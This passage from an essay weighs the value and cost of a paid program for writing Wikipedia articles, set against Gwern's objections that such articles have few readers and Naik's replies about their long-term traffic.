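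The value of the global health articles also depends on whether someone else would have written them. In the first survey, 54% of Slate Star Codex readers said that at least once a month they were surprised to find no Wikipedia page on a topic. Volunteers evidently leave many gaps, but the survey doesn't show how long a page on malaria's history would have stayed missing. It would be fairly easy to check what has happened to the many subjects that Naik suggested to Chen in 2015 and Chen passed over. If volunteers have since written good pages on most of them, the payments mainly brought articles forward by a few years.

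The cost of this additional work is also hard to estimate. Rice received roughly $80,000 from 2015 to mid-2025, and about 57% of that was stipends rather than fees for particular tasks. The stipends may have given him time for projects that are not recorded as paid work, and dividing them among individual pages would be arbitrary.

### The objection about labour and uncertain impact

Gwern made the most detailed case that this kind of work may not be worth the effort, in his comments on Rice's survey. He was writing about Wikipedia editing in general, including his own, rather than Naik's program. He argued that most people skim articles and that specialist subjects have few readers. His website drew about 1,000 views a day, many times more than either of his genetics articles did. He concluded that traffic alone could not justify editing Wikipedia.

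Naik replied that Wikipedia did better than much online content in long-term traffic and in how closely people engaged with the pages. A news article's readership drops sharply after an initial burst, while an encyclopedia article keeps its audience for years. Gwern answered that his own site had steady traffic too, but an established personal site is an unusual comparison, and Rice wrote in the survey write-up that the same content generally gets more readers on Wikipedia. The move to Timelines Wiki in 2017 therefore probably reduced the audience for the contractors' work.

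Gwern thought the work had some value. He had spent years on the article about the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, tracking down statements by its makers, and believed that online discussions of the series had become better informed as a result. The effect took years to appear, and other editors deleted a lot of his material. Another commenter thought that most of the benefit might come from a few readers, such as a senator's aide who learns something from an article and later influences policy. If so, the program could be worth its cost even if the average page had almost no effect, but nobody could tell from a sample of ordinary readers.

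Gwern doubted that any survey could measure this, since people hardly remember how they use Wikipedia, let alone which article changed their minds. He instead suggested an experiment that would add randomly chosen papers or concepts to suitable Wikipedia articles and check whether citations or searches for them rise relative to those not chosen.
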